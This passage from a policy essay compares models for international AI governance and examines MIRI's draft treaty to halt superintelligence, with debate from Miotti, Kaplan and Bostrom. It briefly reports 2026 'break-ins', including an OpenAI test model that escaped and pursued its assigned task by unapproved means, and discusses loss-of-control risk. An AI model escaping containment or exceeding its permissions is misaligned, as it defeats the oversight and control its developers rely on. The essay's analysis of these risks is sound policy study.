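A commission would affect the race only by changing what leaders believe. If a shared assessment convinced leaders in Washington and Beijing that racing is dangerous, each would prefer to hold back as long as the other did too, which makes the race an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma. The assessment would also give countries without AI laboratories information they now get mostly from the companies. For this to work, the commission would need scientists from both the United States and China, and enough other members that nobody could dismiss it as one side's advocacy.

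But the IPCC has much more research to draw on. Ho and colleagues note that a recent IPCC assessment had 234 authors from 66 states and drew on 14,000 papers, whereas research on the risks of advanced AI was thin when they wrote. It has grown since, but much of the best evidence is inside companies and quickly goes out of date, while an IPCC cycle takes five to seven years. The break-ins of July 2026 made Bengio and colleagues' judgement on loss of control look dated within months. Line-by-line approval would also give a sceptical government many chances to delay or weaken a report. Ho and colleagues suggest that less formal panels may be more useful. Even a good panel guarantees little. The IPCC published its first report in 1990, and global emissions kept rising for more than three decades.

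### Common standards and certified jurisdictions

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose an International AI Organization that would certify whole jurisdictions, not companies or models. The scheme has five parts:

1. Regulators in the leading countries license frontier models, the companies that train them and large data centres.
2. The organisation works with these regulators to agree on minimum international standards.
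3. Its auditors check whether each state has put the standards into law and can enforce them.
4. Participating states ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and may refuse to export chips to them.
5. In a stronger version, a state must adopt these trade restrictions to get its own certificate.

Normally, when a state breaks an agreement, another state has to choose to punish it, and most would rather leave that to someone else. If states must adopt the trade restrictions to be certified, the punishment is already in every member's law, and members would have to organise to avoid imposing it. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that if one of the largest markets left, others might follow.

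The model is civil aviation, where the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency with 193 member states, audits how well each state supervises its airlines and publishes the results. ICAO does not impose punishments itself, but the US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines from the United States if that country's regulator falls short of ICAO standards. China and the European Union have related rules. ICAO also helps states improve. After it audited Kyrgyzstan in 2016, experts from Georgia, Turkey, Ukraine and the United States trained the country's regulators on site. The AI organisation could go further and monitor companies directly for governments that cannot afford their own regulator.

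Certification would mainly reduce cross-border harm and the movement of AI development to countries with weak rules. It could give smaller states some say, depending on who sits on the board. To work, it needs most of the large markets to take part, and preferably the states that make advanced chips as well.

A certificate can also be meaningless. In *AI Certification*, Cihon, Kleinaltenkamp and Schuett (2021) identify two common failures in schemes for companies and products. Either companies don't follow the certified practices, or they follow them without achieving the scheme's goal. Certification of states could fail in the same ways. The Financial Action Task Force, which fights money laundering, tries to prevent this by assessing 11 outcomes as well as countries' laws. AI standards would also need frequent revision. Trager and colleagues suggested in 2023 that licensing might start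 at 10²⁴ FLOP, and less than two years later DeepSeek-R1 used about four times that amount.

Certification is easier to enforce in aviation for two reasons. First, an aircraft has to land somewhere, and officials there can turn it away. Software arrives over the internet, and a customs officer cannot tell whether an uncertified model helped to write it. Second, the United States can shut out a small country's airlines with little harm to itself, but the country most likely to refuse AI certification is the United States, which makes most of the leading models. To punish it, other governments would have to deprive their own companies of those models. Certification would therefore be a poor way to make the United States accept rules, though a good way to spread rules it had already accepted.

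### An inspectorate

Under the certification scheme, most governments inspect their own companies. Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), illustrated the weakness of such arrangements with the example of a lift certified as safe by the building's owner. The IAEA, by contrast, sends its own inspectors. After a state declares its nuclear material and sites, they measure the material, fit seals and cameras, and return to check them. If their figures do not match the state's declaration, the agency's board can refer the case to the UN Security Council.

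For AI, states would declare their large data centres and the training runs in them, and international inspectors would check the declarations against what they found. The law professors Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and independently audit limits on the development and deployment of frontier AI. If they are right, the main difficulty is persuading the leading states to let inspectors in.

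An inspectorate is the form best suited to the AI race, because it can detect violations and reassure each side that the other is complying. The United States and China would have to join, and any other state that could host a very large training run would have to join later. If the agency inspected only those two countries, the rest of the world would have no more say than it does now, unless other countries helped to run the agency.

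Most of the IAEA's inspections rest on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970. The treaty let the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 keep their weapons, but they promised to negotiate disarmament. The other members gave up the right to acquire nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for access to civilian nuclear technology. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but nine have them today. The treaty is one reason, along with the cost of a weapons programme and the protection that the superpowers offered their allies.

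India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving. Iraq ran a secret nuclear programme while inspectors visited its declared sites. Trager and colleagues recount that after the 1991 Gulf War exposed this, the IAEA began to use information from national intelligence services. It had staff sign nondisclosure agreements and let only a few of them see the material, which made governments more willing to share it.

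The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires inspections only in states without nuclear weapons. The nuclear powers choose which of their own sites to open, and they all benefit when no other state gets a bomb. Trager and colleagues doubt that the leading AI states have a comparable common interest. An AI treaty on the same terms would let the United States and China keep building frontier AI while other states gave it up. This might limit how many states could build dangerous systems, but it would not restrain the race between those two countries, and it would give other states even less influence. US–Soviet arms control is a closer precedent because the two rivals agreed to inspect each other under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles.

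Nuclear material is also easier to control than AI. The fissile isotope makes up 3–5% of the uranium for a typical power station and about 90% of the uranium for weapons, so a measurement can tell them apart. No similar number separates a safe model from a dangerous one. A thief who steals enriched uranium has only that amount, whereas one who steals a model's weights can copy them without limit. Inspectors who learned how a model was built could take its secrets back to their own countries. Referring a violation to the Security Council would achieve little against the United States or China, since each has a veto.

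*Treaty-Following AI*, a legal article, suggests using AI agents that carry out a government's instructions unless doing so would breach a particular treaty. Other states would then have less need to inspect how the government used its agents, though someone would still have to confirm that the agents worked this way. The idea covers agents that governments deploy, so it would do more to limit military or intelligence uses than to slow a private company's next training run.

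### A joint laboratory

Twelve European states founded CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, in 1954. Its members pay according to national income and have one vote each on its council. Large accelerators were expensive, so the states had a good reason to share them, and the results had little immediate commercial value. CERN's founding convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results.

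Ho and colleagues describe an AI Safety Project in which governments and companies would provide computing power and access to leading models, and researchers from many countries would work on making AI more reliable and harder to misuse. This would reduce harm everywhere if developers adopted the results, and a few rich states and willing companies could start it without waiting for China. It would not stop anyone from racing. Companies might also refuse to share their most valuable models, since a researcher could copy the weights or learn how to build a rival, but Ho and colleagues point out that some research, such as designing tests, needs only the access that an ordinary customer has. The project might also make frontier companies less careful by hiring away their safety staff, and the paper suggests joint appointments to limit this.

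A much more ambitious laboratory would build frontier AI itself. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can.) Member states would ban advanced AI development everywhere except in this one secure laboratory and would share the benefits among themselves. Companies could still make narrower systems.

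MAGIC would have only one team, so nobody could win by cutting corners. This would end the race instead of moderating it. If its membership was broad, MAGIC would also give many more governments a say. But every state able to host frontier training would have to join, because a single outsider would have no competitors. MAGIC would therefore need an inspectorate as well as a laboratory. It would also depend on secrecy, whereas CERN depends on publication, and it would put extraordinary power in one institution.

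The closest precedent is a failed plan to control atomic energy. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic work, beginning with uranium mines. It would license and inspect the rest, and no country could veto punishment for violations. The United States, the only country with atomic bombs, would give them up after the controls were in place. Five days later the Soviet Union proposed banning atomic bombs and destroying existing ones before setting up controls. It also wanted to keep its veto and objected to foreign inspection of its industry. The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. But the plan could not work without Soviet agreement, and the Soviet Union tested its own bomb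 in 1949.

Perhaps no version of the 1946 plan for international control of atomic energy could have succeeded, since Stalin already had a weapons programme and was unlikely to abandon it while only the Americans knew how to make a bomb. AI raises the same problem of who goes first. Chinese leaders could reasonably see Amodei's plan, in which American companies keep their lead until there is a verifiable agreement, as a repeat of the American position in 1946. But the gap is smaller now because China already builds advanced AI, so an agreement need not require it to give up something that only its rival has ever had. The two sides could also avoid the argument over who goes first by taking small steps at the same time, such as each opening one data centre to inspectors. In other ways the problem was easier in 1946, because everyone had seen what an atomic bomb did to Hiroshima and no private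 companies were selling atomic bombs.

A different kind of joint body would share AI without controlling who builds it. Ho and colleagues compare their Frontier AI Collaborative to Gavi, the partnership that funds vaccination in poorer countries. It would buy or develop AI for people whom commercial developers serve badly, and could offer access as a reward for joining a safety agreement. But countries without reliable electricity or trained staff would gain little from access alone, and wide distribution could spread dangerous abilities. Early promises to share benefits are also hard to enforce, which *Treaty-Following AI* lists among the main obstacles to AI treaties. A country that accepts limits now in return for benefits later may find that the leading states no longer need its cooperation when those benefits are due.

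### A framework convention with protocols

A framework convention on AI could begin with general aims, a regular conference, a small permanent staff and perhaps a scientific body, and leave any limits to later protocols. A first protocol might require states to report serious AI incidents, a second might set rules for isolating test environments, and a third might cap training compute. In September 2026, Singapore's foreign minister asked the UN to consider a framework convention (Garekar, 2026, *Singapore proposes a UN framework convention on AI safety*).

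A framework convention would most help countries without a say, because nearly all of them could take part in writing the rules. Protocols on incidents and containment would reduce cross-border harm if the countries where AI developers are based joined them. The AI race would continue unless the United States and China joined a protocol with real limits, which the convention would not require them to do.

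The ozone treaties show how well the method can work. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first required industrialised countries only to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-destroying chemicals, by the end of the century. The parties soon tightened this to a complete phase-out by 1996. They could make these changes by vote, without asking each country to ratify again. Members also stopped trading the chemicals with countries outside the agreement, which made staying out expensive. Developing countries got an extra ten years and, from 1990, a fund that paid for new equipment. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined, and the world has phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered. The ozone layer over most of the world should return to its 1980 condition by about 2040.

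Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* that the Montreal Protocol also encouraged industry to replace CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases. The parties did not agree to phase these down until 2016.

Several conditions helped. British scientists had reported the Antarctic ozone hole in 1985, and the danger of skin cancer was easy to explain. A few companies made most CFCs. The largest, DuPont, had come to support international limits, partly because it could sell the substitutes, and CFCs were a small part of its business. American officials also estimated that a phase-out would benefit the United States even if no other country took part, which meant that the most important country did not face a prisoner's dilemma.

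Frontier AI has some of the same features. Few companies make it, and they depend on scarce chips that governments can keep from outsiders. But experts disagree about the worst dangers, and OpenAI or Anthropic cannot switch to selling something else, because frontier AI is their business. The nearest thing to a CFC substitute would be a method that made AI much safer with little loss of performance or time. If researchers found one, companies would have far less reason to resist a rule requiring it, which could make an international agreement easier to reach.

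Climate negotiations show what happens when these conditions are absent. Countries signed a framework convention in 1992. Cihon, Maas and Kemp note that its first protocol, agreed in Kyoto, took three years to negotiate and another eight to come into force. The United States never ratified it. Negotiators removed most of the binding duties from the 2015 Paris Agreement so that an American president could join without the Senate, and the United States has since withdrawn from it twice.

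Time is the biggest problem for a framework convention on AI. Even the ozone negotiators took almost four years to get from the first treaty to a protocol in force. Amodei's September warning about AI agents covered only the next 6 to 12 months. Governments could save time by writing a short protocol on incidents alongside the convention, but they would probably need a quicker arrangement for anything more urgent.

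### A club that controls access to its market

A club of states could set rules for which AI models are sold in its members' markets without waiting for worldwide agreement. Its members would agree on standards, admit only models whose developers meet them, and invite other states to join on the same terms. *Treaty-Following AI* mentions that middle powers, meaning influential states below the rank of the United States and China, could make access to their markets conditional on meeting such standards. Trager and colleagues think a club could start faster than a worldwide body and that its members would be more willing to trust each other with sensitive information. However, states that had no part in writing the rules may refuse to join later.

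What a club can demand depends on how much business it can withhold. Suppose a developer expects a worldwide profit of V, earns a share s of it in the club, and would lose c by following the club's rules. Compliance pays when:

c < s × V

If V is $40 billion and s is 25%, the developer will accept a cost of up to $10 billion. It will readily pay $200 million for outside testing, but it will do better to leave if the club demands a one-year delay that would cost it $15 billion. Market access is therefore a good way to get tests and incident reports, but a poor way to slow the race to develop AI.

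The cost of a delay, c, falls if every rival also depends on the club's market and so has to delay too, because most of that cost comes from competitors who do not delay. However, Chinese developers have a large market at home, and either government could support a company for military reasons regardless of its sales abroad.

A club of chip suppliers, such as the Netherlands and Taiwan, would be stronger, because a developer cut off from chips cannot make up for it by selling elsewhere. But these suppliers would also have to be willing to defy the United States, which several of them depend on for their defence.

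### One market that sets rules for others

The European Union can set conditions for access to its market without any partner. Its AI Act puts extra duties on providers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the law presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. These providers must assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model, order changes, and restrict the model's sale or withdraw it from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

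A company with a turnover of $50 billion can be fined at most $1.5 billion. A fine of that size is a good reason to file reports on time, but it is small compared with what some companies expect to gain from being first. The power to remove a model from a market of about 450 million people matters more.

European rules sometimes spread without a treaty because a company finds it cheaper to follow one set of rules everywhere. Political scientists call this the Brussels effect. Trager and colleagues cite the EU's data protection law, which influenced company policies and government regulation in at least 120 countries. For AI, the effect should depend on the type of rule. A company normally trains one model for the whole world, so a rule about training models or protecting them from theft will protect people outside Europe too. A rule about release is easier to confine to one region, because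 the company can offer a restricted version in Europe or not release the model there. In 2024 Meta said it would withhold a new Llama model from the EU and blamed unpredictable regulation.

The AI Act also has large gaps as a substitute for international governance. It exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, although its treatment of a company's internal use is less clear. It also exempts systems sold exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Many countries have a similar exemption, and *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) calls the EU's the clearest case. The EU therefore cannot use the Act to limit the military and security side of the AI race, which governments care about most. The Act gives Europeans more influence over American companies, but people in Nigeria or Indonesia have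 no more say over EU law than over US law.

The EU's advantage is that its law already requires some of what a first international protocol might contain. Other countries could copy those duties or recognise European tests without waiting for a treaty.

### One central body or several?

Governments could put these functions in one organisation or divide them among many. Cihon, Maas and Kemp compared the two approaches by looking at earlier international institutions. A central body has more power. Negotiators of environmental treaties, for example, have avoided trade measures for fear of a clash with the World Trade Organization's rules. A central body also saves money, which matters most to poor countries and campaign groups that cannot send experts to a dozen meetings.

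Big negotiations are slow. Nineteen countries took eight months in 1947 to agree on a 26% cut in tariffs. The trade round that began in 1986 involved 125 parties and took 91 months to produce a 38% cut. A single international body is also a convenient target for lobbyists, and if it fails, governments may be unwilling to try again. Cihon, Maas and Kemp add that an institution has to choose between wide membership and strict rules, because each demanding rule gives some state a reason to stay out.

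When separate bodies cover the same issue, governments can take it to whichever one they expect to give them the best result. Rich countries did this with intellectual property, which they moved from a UN trade forum to a specialised agency and then to the World Trade Organization, over the protests of developing countries. But campaigners used the same tactic to get a treaty against landmines when the existing forum was making little progress. Cihon, Maas and Kemp think a well-designed central body could be best, but a badly designed one could be worse than having many bodies.

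A practical reason to start with several bodies for frontier AI is that different functions need different members. A scientific body is more credible with nearly every country in it, while an inspectorate could begin with two. If inspections had to wait for a worldwide organisation, the countries least involved in the AI race could delay the measure most likely to slow it. The bodies would still need to share some definitions. For example, if the inspectors and the certifiers counted training compute differently, a developer could choose the method that gave the lower figure and stay below the limit.

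| Form | Closest model | Problems it addresses | States that must join | Main objection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific assessment body | IPCC | Racing and unequal say, both indirectly | Most states, with scientists from the United States and China | The evidence changes faster than governments can approve reports |
| Certification of jurisdictions | ICAO | Harm abroad and the shift of development to lax countries | Most large markets, preferably with the United States | Hard to enforce against the country that makes most leading models |
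| Inspectorate | IAEA | Racing | The United States and China, then other possible hosts of large training runs | The strongest states would have to let inspectors in |
| Joint safety laboratory | CERN | Harm, if developers use its results | A few rich states, with the leading companies | Companies may refuse access to their best models |
| Sole frontier laboratory (MAGIC) | Baruch Plan | Racing, and unequal say if membership is broad | Every state that could host frontier training | It needs a worldwide ban and concentrates power |
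| Framework convention | Ozone treaties | Unequal say at first, then harm and racing through protocols | Nearly all states, and the United States and China for any limits | It is slow, and states can avoid the important protocols |
| Market-access club | Trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol | Harm from products on sale | Several large markets or the main chip suppliers | Developers would leave before accepting a costly delay |
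| One large market | EU data protection law | Harm from products on sale there | None besides the EU | It misses military AI and much of what happens before release |

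## What would a treaty to stop superintelligence require?

The strictest detailed proposal for controlling AI internationally is the draft agreement that Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in November 2025. It appeared again in July 2026, in the proceedings of the IASEAI conference on AI safety. The agreement has fifteen articles and would stay in force until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

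Under Article I, each member country promises not to develop superintelligence and to stop anyone on its territory from doing so. Because nobody knows how close researchers can safely get to superintelligence, each member must also forbid work that brings it materially closer. When other members take reasonable steps against development in countries outside the agreement, each member must help them or at least not obstruct them.

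The draft defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. An inspector cannot test a model for that, so in practice the draft prohibits training above set numerical limits without permission. Anyone who does so is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence.

### Limits on training and chips

| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval |
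| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The government reports the code, data and expected compute in advance. The developer may use only approved techniques and needs written consent from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model older than the agreement | Banned |

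The upper limit is low, at a tenth of the level at which the EU's AI Act imposes extra duties. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models had already passed it. People could keep using those models, many of which anyone can download, but nobody could retrain them on a large scale.

Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but no one can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They therefore chose a low limit on training compute to leave a margin for error. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (Scher, 2025) compares AI development to driving towards a cliff in fog, where it is sensible to brake early. Earlier treaties have also set limits below the existing maximum. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, for example, made the naval powers scrap dozens of large warships.

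The rules on chips follow from the limits on training. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that its government had declared and that inspectors could visit. Under good conditions, 16 H100s together perform about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so:

- time to reach 10²² FLOP = 10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week
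- time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP = 10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Someone with an undeclared cluster just under the limit could secretly carry out a training run that requires approval, but a banned run would take them two years.

Owners would keep their chips, but those with small clusters might have to move them into a larger facility and use them remotely. Large data centres could stay where they are. Each government would have 120 days to find and register every cluster above the limit. That deadline looks unrealistic, since registering the smallest clusters would take until the second year, according to an appendix to the same paper. Monitors would also follow each new AI chip from the factory to a declared site. Factories they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips, and the governing council could cap the world's annual output.

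Companies could still run existing AI services on monitored chips, which makes the agreement much less costly than a ban on AI. But allowing this assumes that existing models are too weak to do much AI research themselves. Scher and colleagues thought so in August 2025. They also say that once a model can substantially automate AI development, governments will have to control its use as well as the training of its successors, and that this requires more intrusive inspection. Claude now writes most of Anthropic's code. Coding is only part of AI research, but an agreement signed at the end of 2026 would probably need rules on use that the 2025 draft only sketches.

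### Limits on research

A cap on training compute gets weaker every year because researchers find more efficient methods. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. Suppose a model takes 10²⁶ FLOP today. After t years, an equally capable one would take:

10²⁶ ÷ 3ᵗ

The compute required falls to 10²⁴ in a little over four years, at which point the model would no longer exceed the limit. A single discovery can also bring several years' worth of this reduction at once. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the compute required by a factor of about seven.

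The draft therefore also restricts research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, ways to spread training across many small sites, more efficient AI chips and better techniques for making them. A technical body would sort this work into controlled research, which governments must monitor, and prohibited research, which nobody in a member country may conduct, fund, publish or teach. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would remain unrestricted unless it made AI more capable in general.

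Each government would need an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and to punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, track where they work and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and a small group with a new idea might need only ordinary computers. Scher calls verifying the research ban one of the plan's weak points.

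There is a precedent in American nuclear law, which since 1946 has treated information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen works it out. The Supreme Court has never ruled on whether this violates the right to free speech. The government sued a magazine in 1979 to stop an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before it reached the Court.

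### Two governments in charge

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It would act only by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body under the council would keep the register of chips, review training runs and test the models members could still build. Its head could change a limit in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it. Other countries could suggest amendments and attend a review conference every three years, but they would have no vote.

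*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an earlier version on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gave other countries much more power. Every member country had a vote in a general conference, which elected ten countries to a 15-seat council. The other five seats went to the permanent members of the UN Security Council. A simple majority of the council could order a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspicious site.

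In the November version, a challenge inspection needs consensus on a council whose only members are China and the United States. Either country could therefore block an inspection on its own territory or a finding that it had broken the rules. Scher and colleagues expect both to rely heavily on their own intelligence services, and the draft forbids them to interfere with each other's satellite monitoring and similar methods. The researchers think a small council would be quicker and would reflect who has power over AI. This arrangement may well make the agreement easier for both countries to accept, but it lets the two countries most able to cheat stop the official investigation.

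### Violations, outsiders and withdrawal

A country that receives a complaint from another member would have to acknowledge it within 36 hours and give an explanation within five days. If the council found a violation, it could order more monitoring, make the country give up chips or call for sanctions.

Under Article XII, a member with credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence could sabotage the project with a cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. Force would have to be proportionate and a last resort. The attacker would have to explain its reasons publicly and stop when the threat was gone, and it could not use the attack to take territory or change a government. Other members would agree not to retaliate. The council would review each action, but the draft does not require members to get its permission first.

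These rules would also apply to countries that never joined. Members would refuse to sell them AI chips or the machines to make them, and could attack their data centres as a last resort. Scher and colleagues point to the Stuxnet cyberweapon, which destroyed Iranian centrifuges in 2010, and to the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Those attacks are evidence that governments will use force against a technology they fear. But a country outside the treaty would not have agreed to tolerate one. The UN Charter recognises a right of self-defence against armed attack, and lawyers disagree about how far that right lets a state strike first. If the target had nuclear weapons, a strike on a data centre could lead to a much larger war.

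A member could leave with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. After leaving, it would face the same threat of force as any other non-member. These terms would in effect prevent a country that left from building frontier AI.

### The route to an agreement and its costs

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for all this does not exist. They describe one way that governments could get there in six stages:

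1. The United States and China promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. They start to track chips and fund research on verification.
2. They open secure channels between senior officials, exchange confidential reports on their most important AI systems every year, and warn each other before very large training runs.
3. They negotiate limits and test ways of checking how chips are used.
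4. The full agreement takes effect.
5. The world uses the time to work on alignment, unemployment, misuse and the concentration of power.
6. Developers build superintelligence with the resulting safeguards.

The early stages would be useful even if the later ones never happened. MIRI's *Summary* of the draft notes that governments often lack the will for a policy until there is an alarming near miss or a surge of public support. But a gradual approach takes time, and Scher and colleagues also argue that a halt becomes harder to enforce the longer governments wait. The earlier draft on the book's website advised against starting with smaller steps, on the grounds that the situation was already out of hand.

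Scher and colleagues acknowledge the drawbacks of such a treaty. People would miss out on the benefits of more capable AI. The United States would give up its lead. Inspectors might leak commercial or military secrets, and governments could misuse their new powers to monitor computing and researchers. AI companies and financial markets would lose money, probably a great deal. Scher and colleagues note that the market for CFCs was worth around $10 billion at the time of the Montreal Protocol, whereas Nvidia alone was worth $4 trillion in 2025.

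They accept these drawbacks because they think a race to superintelligence is worse. On authoritarian misuse, they argue that between one and ten people might end up in control of the most powerful technology ever made if there is no agreement. They see little value in the American lead because it is too short to solve alignment. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. In the formal model in *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a leader six months ahead can pause for about 12 months before its follower overtakes it. By either estimate, a country acting alone could not pause for the decades that Scher and colleagues think might be necessary without being overtaken.

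### Miotti's case for prohibition

Andrea Miotti, who helped to propose the joint laboratory MAGIC in 2023, now runs the campaign group ControlAI. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, makes a shorter argument for a ban, with four main premises:

1. Nobody knows how to control AI that is vastly more capable than people, and AI's abilities are growing much faster than research on controlling it.
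2. Even if one developer found a solution, another could go ahead without it.
3. Superintelligence that nobody controls would endanger every country, including the one that built it.
4. Governments can still enforce a ban, because advanced chips come from a few suppliers and large data centres are easy to see. Within a few years, better algorithms and hardware could make this impossible.

In *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, Miotti (2026) concludes that the United States should ban superintelligence at home and then form a coalition that uses export controls, sanctions and shared intelligence against anyone who tries to build it. Writing after the July break-ins, Miotti urged governments not to wait for another warning.

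If the third premise is true, the treaty should be fairly stable, because no government would gain by cheating. But that premise is about superintelligence that nobody controls, so it depends on the first. A president who thinks American companies can control superintelligence would still face the prisoner's dilemma. Miotti also points out that people called nuclear non-proliferation unrealistic, yet no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. However, fear of retaliation may explain this at least as well as the treaty does, and a ban on superintelligence would have to bind the strongest countries too.

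### Is the evidence strong enough?

Jerry Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, answered Miotti in Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*. Kaplan supports regulation of AI but thinks the extinction scenario is science fiction. He argues that computers have only the goals people give them and that self-improvement always reaches a limit. He also doubts that anyone could distinguish research that leads to superintelligence from research that does not, so he thinks a ban would have to cover all advanced AI, including systems that might design vaccines or prevent most road deaths.

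Kaplan's example is OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI had switched off safeguards for the test and told the model to look for complex ways to attack. After it escaped, the model finished its task and reported the results. This is good evidence that the model had no hidden goals. But people who worry about loss of control also worry about AI that pursues an assigned goal by means nobody approved, which is what happened here. The limit on self-improvement also offers little reassurance unless there is reason to think it lies near human ability.

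Drawing a line is a more serious problem. The draft by Scher and colleagues uses compute limits and a list of approved techniques, which inspectors can apply but which would stop some harmless work. Its exceptions for self-driving cars and medicine answer part of Kaplan's complaint about lost benefits. They help less with discoveries that depend on general-purpose models, because nobody could train a much better one.

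The break-ins make loss of control more plausible, but the claim that it would lead to human extinction is still a forecast. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of researchers from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. Scher and colleagues argue that a 10% chance is more than enough to justify the agreement, because societies impose strict rules on nuclear power for risks hundreds of times less likely. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million could reasonably reject the agreement.

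### The cost of waiting

Even someone who accepts a 10% risk might oppose a long halt. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to dangerous surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure most of what kills them.

Bostrom assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that they would have about 1,400 if superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone at once, building it immediately increases life expectancy when:

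(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the left side would be (1 − x) × 60 and the highest acceptable risk would be about 33%.

Launching now and never launching are not the only options, so Bostrom also asks how long to wait while safety research reduces the risk. Someone with an average of 40 years left has roughly a 2.5% chance of dying in any given year. Waiting another year is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the chance of a safe launch by more than about 2.5% of its current value. If a year of research cuts the risk from 10% to 8%, the chance of safety rises from 90% to 92%, a relative gain of 2.2%, so it is better to launch. If it cuts the risk from 30% to 24%, the chance of safety rises from 70% to 76%, a relative gain of 8.6%, so it is better to wait. In Bostrom's results, the best delay is usually less than ten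 years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow.

For these results, Bostrom deliberately counts only people who are already alive. Extinction would also prevent all future generations from existing, and anyone who gives weight to them will accept a much longer delay. The large numbers also depend on superintelligence ending ageing, which nobody can promise.

Bostrom's preferred timing also conflicts with the draft. Under many of his assumptions, the best plan is to develop the necessary ability quickly and then pause briefly before full use. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, because a dangerous model is harder to control once it exists.

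### Free inquiry and what builds up during a halt

*Banning AI Superintelligence Would Be a Historic Mistake* (2025), from the Washington technology policy institute ITIF, summarises an article by Daniel Castro. He argues that a ban would break with America's tradition of protecting "the freedom to think and innovate" and that countries which restrict inquiry fall behind. He would rather audit high-risk systems and monitor incidents. The warning about falling behind applies mostly to a country that stops alone, since an effective treaty would hold back its rivals too. The argument about freedom applies to any ban on research, and is especially strong against a draft that would forbid people to publish or teach certain ideas.

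Another objection is that AI could advance very suddenly when a halt ends if companies keep buying chips and researchers keep improving algorithms while training is on hold. People call this stock of unused capacity an overhang.

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a laboratory that pauses development while its computing power keeps growing. The pause adds some risk, because the laboratory still has an AI model that could do harm. But the laboratory then spends less time in each of the later, more dangerous stages. In one scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the paper's measure of accumulated risk and later reduces it by 0.201. The two effects cancel out if the pause begins at 12.8 months, and a pause that begins later increases total risk. These results assume that working twice as fast only doubles the risk per month. If it more than doubles the risk,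 perhaps because people skip tests, the faster work after a pause could add risk.

The draft by Scher and colleagues would keep the overhang small by restricting research on algorithms and chips, and by letting the council cap chip production. Castro's argument is strongest against those restrictions, but a halt can't keep an overhang from growing unless it limits what scientists may do. Leaving research free may be better for a pause of a year or two, but a halt of several decades would fail without limits on research.

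### When should the halt end?

Scher and colleagues suggest that members might lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of success over several years and experts agreed that their methods worked. They would also want strong controls on misuse and a single AI project under worldwide monitoring. They leave the details open, and Finke (2026) looks for something more definite in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*.

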